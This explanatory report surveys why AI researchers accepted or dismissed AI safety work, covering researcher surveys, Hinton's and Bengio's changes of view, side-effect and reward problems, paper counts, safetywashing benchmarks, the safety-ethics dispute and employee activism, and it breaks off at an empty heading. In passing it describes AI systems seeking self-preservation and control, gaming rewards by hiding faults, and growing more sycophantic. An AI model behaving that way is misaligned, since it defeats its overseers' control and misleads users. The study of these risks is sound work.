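Field found that opinions formed two clusters. People in the "controllable tool" cluster expect future AI to have no goals of its own, think humans can always turn it off, and consider the risks overstated. Those in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think researchers should worry. Hobbhahn had often met the first view as an intuition that AI is just a tool and will do what people want.

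Field connects the split to Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments to reason about very advanced systems. The clusters are loose groups of statements whose answers tended to go together, with correlations as low as 0.25, and many individuals hold some views from each.

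Field's most discussed finding is that the least concerned people knew the least about AI safety. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

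However, Field wrongly states in his abstract that 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In his detailed results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, so at least 37% had heard of it. Respondents could also know the idea without knowing the term, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

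The relationship between knowledge and concern was also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.30 with the belief that people can always turn AI off, accounting for about 9% of the variation in that belief. It correlated at only 0.09 with the view that researchers should be concerned. The safety researchers may account for part of the pattern, because they know the vocabulary and chose their job because of the danger. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for the academics.

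Reading the arguments for AI risk may make researchers worry, or researchers who already worry may be more likely to read them. Philosophers of religion are much more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, but few people would conclude that the others are atheists because they haven't read enough. Beliefs about timelines might also explain both worry and reading, since someone who thinks AGI is two centuries away will probably be neither worried nor well read on the subject.

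Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four readings: Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, a vivid forecast of near-term AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance, and no text clearly moved them more than the others. They found Russell's text the most convincing.

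The readings in Field's survey had less effect than a good explanation should have if ignorance were the main cause of unconcern. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so it could have detected only a large change. A short excerpt can also teach people only a little. Gates's conversations lasted much longer and let people raise objections, and half of those who answered the later email reported a lasting effect.

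Gates's interviews provide better evidence that ignorance was not the main obstacle to taking up safety work. Thirty of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument had never heard of AI alignment. They found the argument plausible after a few minutes' explanation, but it did not make them want to work on alignment. Better explanations may therefore increase agreement without leading many more researchers to take up safety work.

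### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio knew far more about neural networks than almost anyone Gates or Field questioned. Krueger says both played down long-term risk in the mid-2010s. In 2023, both announced that they now took it very seriously and explained why.

Hinton left Google that May at the age of 75. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he gave his age as one reason and a change of mind about digital intelligence as another. Fortune (2023) quotes him telling an interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

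Hinton's change of view began with a technical problem, how to use analog computation to save energy. On a panel at CBMM, a research centre at MIT, he described an "epiphany" that digital systems might be a better form of intelligence than the brain. Engineers can run many identical copies of a digital model and share what one copy learns with all the others at once, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it to others slowly.

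Hinton was also impressed by what the models could do. Google's language model PaLM had explained why a joke he had just made up was funny, an ability he had long told people was much further off. He had expected AI to surpass people in 30 to 50 years, but now thought 5 to 20 years more likely.

Brown quotes Hinton as warning that a machine able to set its own subgoals would find more control "a very good subgoal because it helps you achieve other goals". This is instrumental convergence, the argument that Gates had put to 97 researchers a year earlier. The argument had not improved since then, but it had become more important because Hinton's forecast had changed.

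In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He understood the argument intellectually but had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and he continued his own research on giving neural networks the ability to reason.

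Many of Bengio's colleagues shared his reasons for not worrying at the time. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to be frightening, and nobody could design safeguards for future machines that would probably work quite differently. But by 2022 he had helped produce the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, led an international working group on responsible AI, and supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He is therefore a clear counterexample to the theory that researchers neglected long-term risk because they disliked moral questions.

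When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computation and data. He had also spent two years on a method that might give such models the reasoning ability they still lacked. He shortened his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and only then began to read more about safety. He concluded that nobody knew how to make a capable AI agent controllable.

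In Bengio's account, conscience is partly an obstacle. He writes that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, so they look for reassuring arguments when someone suggests that the work may be destructive. He told Time that facing this possibility was like learning that he had been building a bomb when he thought he had been acting well all his life. By this reasoning, a researcher with strong moral commitments may find the argument harder to accept than a cynic would, because it is a greater threat to the researcher's self-image. But Bengio's love for his grandchild, who was 20 months old, made the danger harder to dismiss.

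In both cases, new capabilities started the change. They shortened each man's forecast, which strengthened an argument that Bengio had certainly met before and Hinton very probably had. Moral feeling affected what they did next. According to Time, Hinton regretted helping to create the technology, and he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months. But neither man's own account begins with guilt or someone else's moral appeal.

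These are recollections, and people who change their minds tend to remember an orderly sequence of reasons. Both men were also famous and at the height of their careers or near the end of them, so they had little to fear from reviewers and hiring committees and were unusually free to act. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same models but, as Field notes, still put the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. More capable systems made the danger easier to believe in, but a researcher still had to accept the reasoning that connects capability with loss of control.

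### After ChatGPT

Several of the objections Gates's interviewees raised depended on the state of AI in early 2022, when the best example was GPT-3, which could write passable text and some code. Those who thought AGI would never happen most often said they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Others wanted an example of misalignment in an existing system before they would consider working on the problem. By August 2023, Bengio could point to AutoGPT, which turned a language model into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. Capable agents have since become common, so a researcher who asks for an example today is much easier to satisfy.

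Even before ChatGPT, Hobbhahn found his conversations in 2022 much more productive than those of three years earlier. He credited his own improvement as a speaker and three other changes: safety researchers had learned to explain themselves in academic language, some respected academics now took the risk seriously, and AI had become capable enough for listeners to picture the danger. The first two of these don't depend on how powerful AI is, so progress in AI alone does not explain the friendlier reception.

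Safety research has also become more socially acceptable as more people have come to expect AI to transform society. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to how people react to someone recruiting for a religion.

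Even so, many researchers were still not worried about AGI after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. In Field's survey, conducted after both releases, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought that existing machine learning methods could produce it. Those figures are already old for AI research, and the same people might answer differently now.

Progress in AI also doesn't remove practical obstacles such as the wrong skills, a supervisor with other plans or a contract that ends in a year. Hinton's advice to young researchers comes closer to addressing these. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he asks them to compare the number of people making AI better with the much smaller number trying to keep it under control, and to consider where they could have the most impact. An ambitious student can act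 on that advice without feeling guilty about AI, if someone will supervise the work, pay for it and publish it.

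## How did safety research gain acceptance, and did it leave ethics behind?

In early 2016, a student who wanted to work on AI safety could find many warnings but few problems that a machine learning conference would recognize as research. That June, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of five such problems. By 2025, the main AI conferences were accepting slightly more papers on safety than on AI ethics. Some critics think safety research gained acceptance partly by leaving out moral questions.

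### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined its subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It mentioned the best-known example, a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal, but argued that discussing accidents did not require such "extreme scenarios" and that raising them could lead to imprecise speculation. Olah announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), where he called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". He described the paper's five problems as minor at the time but said they would matter in future systems.

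"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned a moral worry about side effects into an engineering problem. Suppose a robot earns a reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because its objective doesn't include the vase. Its designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list everything it might ruin. The example illustrates Russell's point about neglected variables with a robot that a graduate student could simulate.

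Amodei and colleagues looked for a penalty that would cover all such damage without a list. The simplest one charges the robot for any change to its surroundings:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(s_now, s_start)

Here d measures how far the room is from its starting state, and λ sets how heavily changes are penalized. This penalty is flawed because it would make the robot resist every change, including those made by other people. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, so that the robot is penalized only for its own effects. But doing nothing can also cause damage, for example if the robot stops while carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan can be treated as constant or as always changing.

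Another proposal was to penalize the robot's influence, measured by how precisely its actions can control what happens next. Under this measure, a button that cuts off power to a million houses would count as a single yes-or-no choice. The penalty could also lead the robot to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. Amodei and colleagues pointed out these failures themselves, which gave readers specific problems to fix.

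They also suggested an experiment in which an agent moves a block past obstacles such as vases, with a new layout each time, and has to learn to avoid them without being told. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested a similar idea with a puzzle based on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid. The agent's reward depends only on reaching its goal, but the researchers judge it by a separate score that subtracts 5 points if it leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves one in a corner. Two agents can therefore earn the same reward but differ by 10 points on the researchers' score, and that difference measures the side effect.

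A researcher could work on this puzzle without having a view on superintelligence, and a reviewer could check whether a new method beat the old one. That suited AI researchers, who valued performance on standard tests in their most cited papers and preferred technical introductions to safety over philosophical ones.

But the puzzle works only because its designers had already decided which changes were bad. Amodei and colleagues knew that the real aim was to avoid harming other people's interests, and noted that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. In an office or a city, people disagree about which changes are harmful, and no measure of distance can settle those disagreements. Much of AI ethics is about them. The paper treated ethics as a neighbouring subject, listing fairness, privacy and misuse among related problems and calling research on them urgent.

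Amodei and colleagues also suggested why researchers had neglected accidents. Side effects are more likely in complex environments, and an agent may need to be fairly sophisticated before it can cheat on its reward in a dangerous way. If they were right, researchers had ignored these problems mainly because their systems were too simple to have them. This could plausibly explain the lack of experiments, but it doesn't explain the lack of theory, since Wiener had described the problem in 1960 with nothing more advanced than a checkers program to draw on.

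### Polite indifference

Krueger was starting his doctorate at about this time. In his memoir, he recalls that the paper and the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference gave the subject some legitimacy, and that open mockery became rarer. When strangers at conferences asked about his work, he told them he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would answer "That's cool" and describe their own work, on computer vision for example. If he asked whether the danger worried them, they said not really. He felt they were treating him like a cult member whose beliefs it was best not to discuss.

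This tolerant indifference may have been ordinary good manners, since scientists hear about hundreds of projects they have no intention of joining. Krueger also opened the description of his work with extinction, which was unlikely to start a technical conversation. Hobbhahn later learned not to open that way. But tolerance was useful to a student, who needs reviewers and supervisors to accept a topic more than to share the worry behind it. The indifference had limits, though. Krueger remembers a growing complaint that talk of superintelligence was a distraction, and he traces the later quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics to that complaint.

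### Human feedback

Another problem on the 2016 list, scalable oversight, turned out to have commercial value. It arises when people can judge a result, but not as often as training requires. The user of an office might need hours to decide whether a robot had cleaned it properly, which is too slow to give the robot all the feedback it needs. Amodei and colleagues suggested collecting a few careful judgements and training a model to predict the rest. The robot might learn, for example, that visible dirt usually means a dissatisfied user. Occasional careful checks would also discourage it from hiding the dirt under a rug.

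Developers of language models now use a version of this idea, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the method is useful because people find it easier to judge an answer to a complex language task than to write one. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method.

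Customers want a product that does what they ask, so companies now had a reason to pay for alignment that did not depend on anyone's views about extinction or moral philosophy. But this commercial version of alignment is narrower than the original worry. A person's choice between two summaries shows only which summary they prefer, and they may have picked the more competent one. Training on such choices makes a model more helpful, but it does not establish what the model would do with goals and powers that nobody had tested.

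### Counting the papers

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro measured how far safety research had spread. They studied 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences, four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass kept only the ethics and safety papers for which that concern was the main goal or as important as any other.

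Silva defined ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Safety meant work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. By these definitions, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213, and its share stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety passed ethics only in 2025. Its lead was wider at the seven machine learning and language conferences, where it made up 6.4% of papers and ethics 4.2%.

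A second language model agreed with the first on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper after the first pass. The models agreed less on whether safety or ethics was an important enough goal for a paper to stay in the study (kappa 0.46). Classification errors could shift the totals but could hardly produce a thirteenfold rise in safety's share.

The definition of safety is a bigger problem. Silva classed an attack on an image classifier as reliability research, but the same sort of attack on a language model as safety research. A researcher who switched from images to chatbots in 2023 could therefore become a safety researcher by this count without changing interests. Silva's rules also exclude much of what Amodei and colleagues had called safety, such as making simpler systems robust in unfamiliar conditions. Silva compared the results with those of Roytburg and Miller, who used a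 broader definition. Of 1,882 papers they had classed as safety, only 27% qualified under Silva's rules. In Roytburg and Miller's own collection, which covers roughly the same years, the two fields were almost equal, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics.

By 2022, researchers had had the list of problems for six years, and most respondents to the AI Impacts survey wanted safety to have higher priority. Yet safety accounted for only 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023, so a list of workable problems and majority support were not enough to produce much research of the kind Silva counts. The share rose to 4.0% in 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, which had hardly changed researchers' stated support for safety.

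Capable language models may have changed what researchers did more than what they believed. They gave every laboratory a system to study and attack, and gave companies a reason to fund the work. They also shortened forecasts of AGI, and the paper counts don't distinguish that effect from the others. Papers take time to write and publish, so part of the rise in 2024 may also reflect earlier changes in opinion.

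The topics of the safety papers fit the practical explanation better. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) and alignment training make up 72% of the papers, and researchers can do all three on existing models. The most theoretical category, the foundations of agents and alignment, shrank from about 18% of safety papers in 2020 to less than 1% in 2025. Its share fell because newcomers joined other parts of the field, while the number of papers in it rose slightly, from about six a year to about eight.

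### Did acceptance change the content?

Silva argues that the dangers cited in public to justify safety research are almost absent from the field's papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. This count understates the connection because Silva labels papers by method, and someone may study the inside of a neural network in order to detect deception one day. The study also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where AI companies publish much of their work on dangerous capabilities. But a reader of conference papers would still learn more about making chatbots refuse requests than about losing control of AI.

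The abstracts of safety papers also seldom mention harm to people or social groups. Silva found such harm in 11% of them, compared with 78% for ethics papers. Abstracts that mention only harmful content or catastrophe in general did not count, which lowers the figure for safety. About 1% of safety papers include a study of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers.

A more technical complaint is that some safety research measures the same thing as ordinary AI research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this by comparing benchmarks, the standard tests used to score models. They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the first principal component of the results, the weighted combination of tests that best separates strong models from weak ones, and it accounted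 for 71% of the variation between models.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on safety benchmarks, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% would mean that the most capable model was also the safest, the second most capable the second safest, and so on. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. Some of the results were:

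| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Used in research on overseeing stronger systems | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
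| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A company could therefore improve its results on the first four tests by training a bigger model, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", whether or not anyone means to mislead. The negative figures are more worrying because they mean that more capable models behaved worse. Greater capability did not solve sycophancy, for instance, and seems to have aggravated it.

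The research behind the first four tests may still be useful despite these results. The models ranged from very small to large, and a small model will do badly on almost any test that requires it to understand the question. Among models of similar ability, a safety method could still make a difference. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, a popular measure in research on whether models are appropriately uncertain. It can be useful for comparing methods on a single model, but across different models its correlation with accuracy is above 95%. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones could give different results.

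Ren and colleagues, who work mostly at safety organizations and universities, want safety research to concentrate on what ordinary progress in AI will not provide. By that standard, the bias benchmarks typical of AI ethics did better than the alignment benchmarks. Bias benchmarks can still be misused, however. BBQ includes a set of unambiguous questions only for comparison, and scores on these questions closely follow capability, yet Google DeepMind has reported those scores as a safety result.

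The survey and interviews by Bo and colleagues help explain why safety research relies so much on automatic tests. They asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics to rate ways of studying four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. Some methods involved people, such as trying out a safeguard on users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. Technical researchers preferred studying people less strongly than researchers who examine technology in its social setting did. Some interviewees gave good reasons for caution about studies with people, such as badly controlled experiments and AI models that change before a study is finished. Others described a prejudice in favour of numbers. One said her colleagues would assume she was doing "'woman' research" if she ran studies with people.

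Practical constraints, however, were a bigger obstacle than contempt. All the groups large enough to compare wanted to do more research on people. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time (2.6) and lack of funding (2.3) as the greatest barriers, and the effect on their careers as one of the smallest (0.9). One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a roughly $300,000 study of how people work with AI. A small budget may well lead researchers who care about people to write benchmarks instead of studying them.

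The low rating for careers is surprising, given how often other researchers mention them, and it may not hold for everyone. A doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that his or her adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI. The student planned to slip in the important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Bo and colleagues found most of their respondents through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so they probably missed many people who see no value in such studies. They also warn against "human-washing", or adding a few participants to a project to make it look well grounded.

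### The distraction argument

The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety became much louder in 2023, after two open letters about the dangers of advanced AI. A *Nature* editorial that year asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, called existential risk a ghost story. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, collected such remarks and looked for similar ones from AI safety. He found that nearly all the calls for the other side to be quiet came from AI ethics, although he had expected both camps to accuse each other of stealing attention.

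Häggström, a mathematician, says his sympathies lie mostly with safety, so his sample of remarks may not be neutral. The asymmetry may also exist simply because a group that is gaining attention has little reason to complain about its rivals. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said of a conference meant for both groups that "the safety groups have money and presence".

The distraction argument depends on two claims: that long-term risk is too unlikely to deserve much effort, and that attention to safety reduces attention to ethics. Häggström points out that the second claim holds only if the total amount of attention is fixed. If talk of catastrophe makes people think harder about AI in general, ethics may gain too. He cites two preliminary studies, neither conclusive. Erich Grunewald found that several measures of attention and funding for AI ethics rose during 2023, after the surge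 of publicity about existential risk, though many other things changed that year, including the number of people using chatbots. In an experiment by D. Friedrich, people who had first been exposed to safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical problems.

In Silva's counts, ethics and safety together rose from about 5% of the papers at the ten conferences in 2020 to about 12% in 2025. The total was not fixed, and safety did not grow by taking over space that ethics had held. Counts of papers cannot rule out the possibility that ethics would have grown faster without a competitor.

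The distraction argument is stronger when applied to company policy. The leading AI companies publish frameworks that specify which findings about a model would require them to add safeguards or stop. Silva reports that these frameworks cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but that most have no such threshold for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. A company may deal with discrimination under other rules, so a missing threshold doesn't prove neglect. But the frameworks influence which tests the companies build, and so which research they are likely to fund.

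### Gebru and Torres's critique

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attacked AI safety more fundamentally, arguing that much of the movement comes from a group of overlapping ideologies they call TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter greatly in deciding what to do now). They trace these ideologies to the eugenics movement and its ranking of people by intelligence. According to Gebru and Torres, believers hope superintelligence will bring a utopia and fear it will bring an apocalypse, and the fear drives them to build it first. Silva adds that people trying to save all future humanity will not regard harm to one group, such as Black people, as a catastrophe.

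In a 2023 study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described some of the same features of the safety community less polemically. As Silva summarizes the study, the community developed largely outside universities and shares methods, funding sources and a commitment to preventing catastrophe. Ahmed and colleagues also observed that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it.

Pointing to an argument's origin can't show that it is false. The robot breaks the vase regardless of what its programmer thinks about the distant future. But origins can help explain which questions researchers in a field ask and who feels welcome there. Häggström rejects the critique but concedes that it fits some of the facts. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and their companies kept racing to build more powerful systems.

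Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton unfairly. Hinton had said that a digital intelligence replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. In the same sentence, he added that these harms were already occurring and that people urgently needed to confront them. Gebru and Torres left out this addition, which makes Hinton seem to dismiss the harms. Silva ends the quotation at the same point.

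Häggström's explanations for the hostility are weaker. He suggests, among other things, that critics who see politics as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups find it hard to make sense of a danger that threatens everyone equally, though he admits this is speculation. Guesses about opponents' motives are no more reliable from the safety side than from its critics, and this one overlooks a simpler possibility, that many of the critics find the forecasts unconvincing. He is more persuasive when he argues that the two fields should be allies against people who want to develop AI with as few restrictions as possible.

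### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stay within one field, but some of their other results suggest less division between safety and ethics. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection, 51% had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also found that 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, which they take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" to the same network at random, the figure was still 53%. Most of the concentration must therefore come from the ordinary structure of AI research, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

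Safety and ethics researchers are still somewhat separate. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of the possible pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. Roytburg and Miller did not measure any other pair of specialities, so it is hard to tell whether this gap is unusual. Vision and language specialists probably also write mostly with colleagues in their own field, without being hostile to each other.

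The two groups also don't seem to disagree much about the dangers. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers and those who study the social side of AI gave similar ratings for the severity of four risks, including human extinction, and differed mainly over methods. The respondents were willing to attend a conference with both groups, however, so they are likely to be more conciliatory than most.

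Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose to end the division by defining AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include work on bias, privacy and misinformation. Funders and governments would then have to compare projects on their merits, and experts on social harms would have a place in political discussions of AI safety. But the better-funded field could absorb the other. Silva warns against treating the new counts as a reason to bring research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms".

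### What the split cost

The dispute probably did little to slow safety research as a whole, which grew fastest when the dispute was most public. It may have discouraged some people earlier, when safety offered few jobs and colleagues were calling it a distraction. Ethics research also grew throughout the period, although it may have lost influence over companies and governments, which paper counts don't measure.

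The damage is easier to see in problems that need both fields. Several papers in Silva's collection found that toxicity filters, hate-speech detectors and alignment training can harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. These tools are meant to make AI systems safer, yet the papers describe the harm as a matter of ethics. Of the 254 papers in the collection that deal substantially with race, only three use the language of safety to describe racial harm. Silva's definitions tend to place research on social bias in the ethics class, but Silva measured the wording of the abstracts separately. An engineer who read only the safety papers could build a filter that passed every standard test without learning that it blocked the ordinary speech of African American English speakers.

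## What happens when researchers inside AI companies act on their concerns?

Employees who want an AI system redesigned, delayed or cancelled need the company that owns it to agree. Since 2018, staff at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to influence their employers with letters, resignations and public warnings. Some got what they asked for, and others lost their jobs. Two studies of less famous technology workers help explain why the outcomes differed.

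### Launches, metrics and reorganizations

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on making AI products more responsible at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or because company lawyers had advised them not to take part.

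The interviewees rarely met open contempt for ethics. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies (all the names are invented), said that everyone was happy to help her. Some engineers became defensive, and others tried to hand all the work back to the ethics staff. But the main complaint was that ethics staff lacked authority. Morgan, a former engineer, said that no vice-president would defend an ethics team that got in the way of a product launch.

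Launch dates mattered so much partly because executives set them to beat investors' expectations. Product managers controlled the time and money for work such as relabelling a faulty dataset. They often consulted the ethics staff only after engineers had trained the model, when any serious objection meant a delay. Conference reviewers also see projects too late, after researchers have trained the model.

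Companies also judged teams by metrics such as revenue or monthly users, but fairness had no accepted metric. Engineers who tried a fairness toolkit asked whether they needed a score of 80% or 85%, and the ethics staff often had no clear answer. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that restricting the platform would lose the company less money than leaving it alone. He never saw anyone find such proof, and without it the company carried on as before.

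James had three different bosses during his three-month internship. Frequent reorganizations are especially hard on people who have no formal power and rely on personal relationships, because they can lose their allies and any record of what their predecessors tried each time.

Some ethics workers adapted by changing their vocabulary. Kate rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This approach works when the harm is also a product defect, but it is less useful when the harm is profitable or when the best solution is to leave AI out of a feature, as several interviewees had found.

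Those who objected more openly took a personal risk. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one who found a problem just before a launch and had to blow the whistle without protection. Ayesha, a Black doctoral student, observed that the people most committed to the work often belonged to groups that face discrimination, so the risk fell mostly on them.

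Ali and colleagues heard little from managers, and ethics staff may be too ready to blame them. One exception, a director called Siva, had never felt the need to consult his company's fairness team. He said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticized it for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some managers ignore ethics staff because they don't know the staff exist.

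A few interviewees worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive cases to a committee. They mostly approved of this, so a company can remove at least some of these obstacles if its leaders want to.

### When an engineer objects

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It’s about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work, and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses were the most common concern (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The outcome depended heavily on how much of the employer's business the concern called into question:

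| What the engineer questioned | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | Suspect results in a safety simulation for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that would deny some people insurance | The client refused to change it, a manager threatened dismissal, and the engineer quit |
| A product | Telecom software that an engineer suspected was a tool for government surveillance | The engineer felt powerless because customers were already using it |
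| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer thought that objecting would amount to asking the founders to close the company |

Engineers sometimes changed a project, often by giving a reason other than their real one. One machine learning researcher, worried about software that identifies strangers from their faces, persuaded his managers to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He argued that the team was too short of staff for the harder task. An outsider would see no sign of his ethical concern in that decision, so public records probably understate how often such concerns affect products.

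Others refused the work outright. One engineer, who feared that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients, told his manager to discipline or fire him because he would not do it. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Another turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wished he had accepted the contract and done the job badly.

Money often determined who could refuse. One interviewee could afford to leave because he had received life insurance money when his father died. Contractors depended on clients, and charities on donors. A director told an aid worker who had raised a concern that the sector was small and that the worker's career in it was pretty much over.

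Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so they can't show how common such concerns are. IT Brew (2026) reports that in a separate survey of 421 developers by Norwegian researchers, over half had regretted the social impact of a project they had worked on for their current employer. Neither study was confined to AI. Only one of Widder and colleagues' interviewees worked at a very large technology company at the time. A specialist whom several AI companies want to hire can refuse more safely than a contractor with one client.

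### Google from 2018 to 2021

Employees who act together are harder to replace. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes 150 documented collective actions by technology workers. In one of the best known, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, which used the company's software to analyse drone footage for the US military. They wanted Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned.

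Google let the contract expire, and the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. Google also published principles that ruled out work on weapons. It did not give up all military work, and in February 2025 it dropped the weapons pledge too. The protesters had won a policy change that lasted less than seven years. They had several advantages: most AI researchers shared their dislike of weapons work, the target was a single contract, and Google earned nearly all its money elsewhere.

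In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote a paper with several colleagues on the environmental impact and biases of ever larger language models, a technology in which Google was investing heavily. Google told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Google's head of AI said the paper had ignored too much relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying, and the company replied that it accepted her resignation. She said it had fired her, and *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) also calls it a firing.

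Mitchell then searched her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google fired her in February 2021 and accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company. After many staff protested, Google promised to change how it reviewed research papers and handled sensitive departures. The paper still came out, but Google had lost both leaders of the team that was supposed to make such arguments inside the company.

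### OpenAI in 2024

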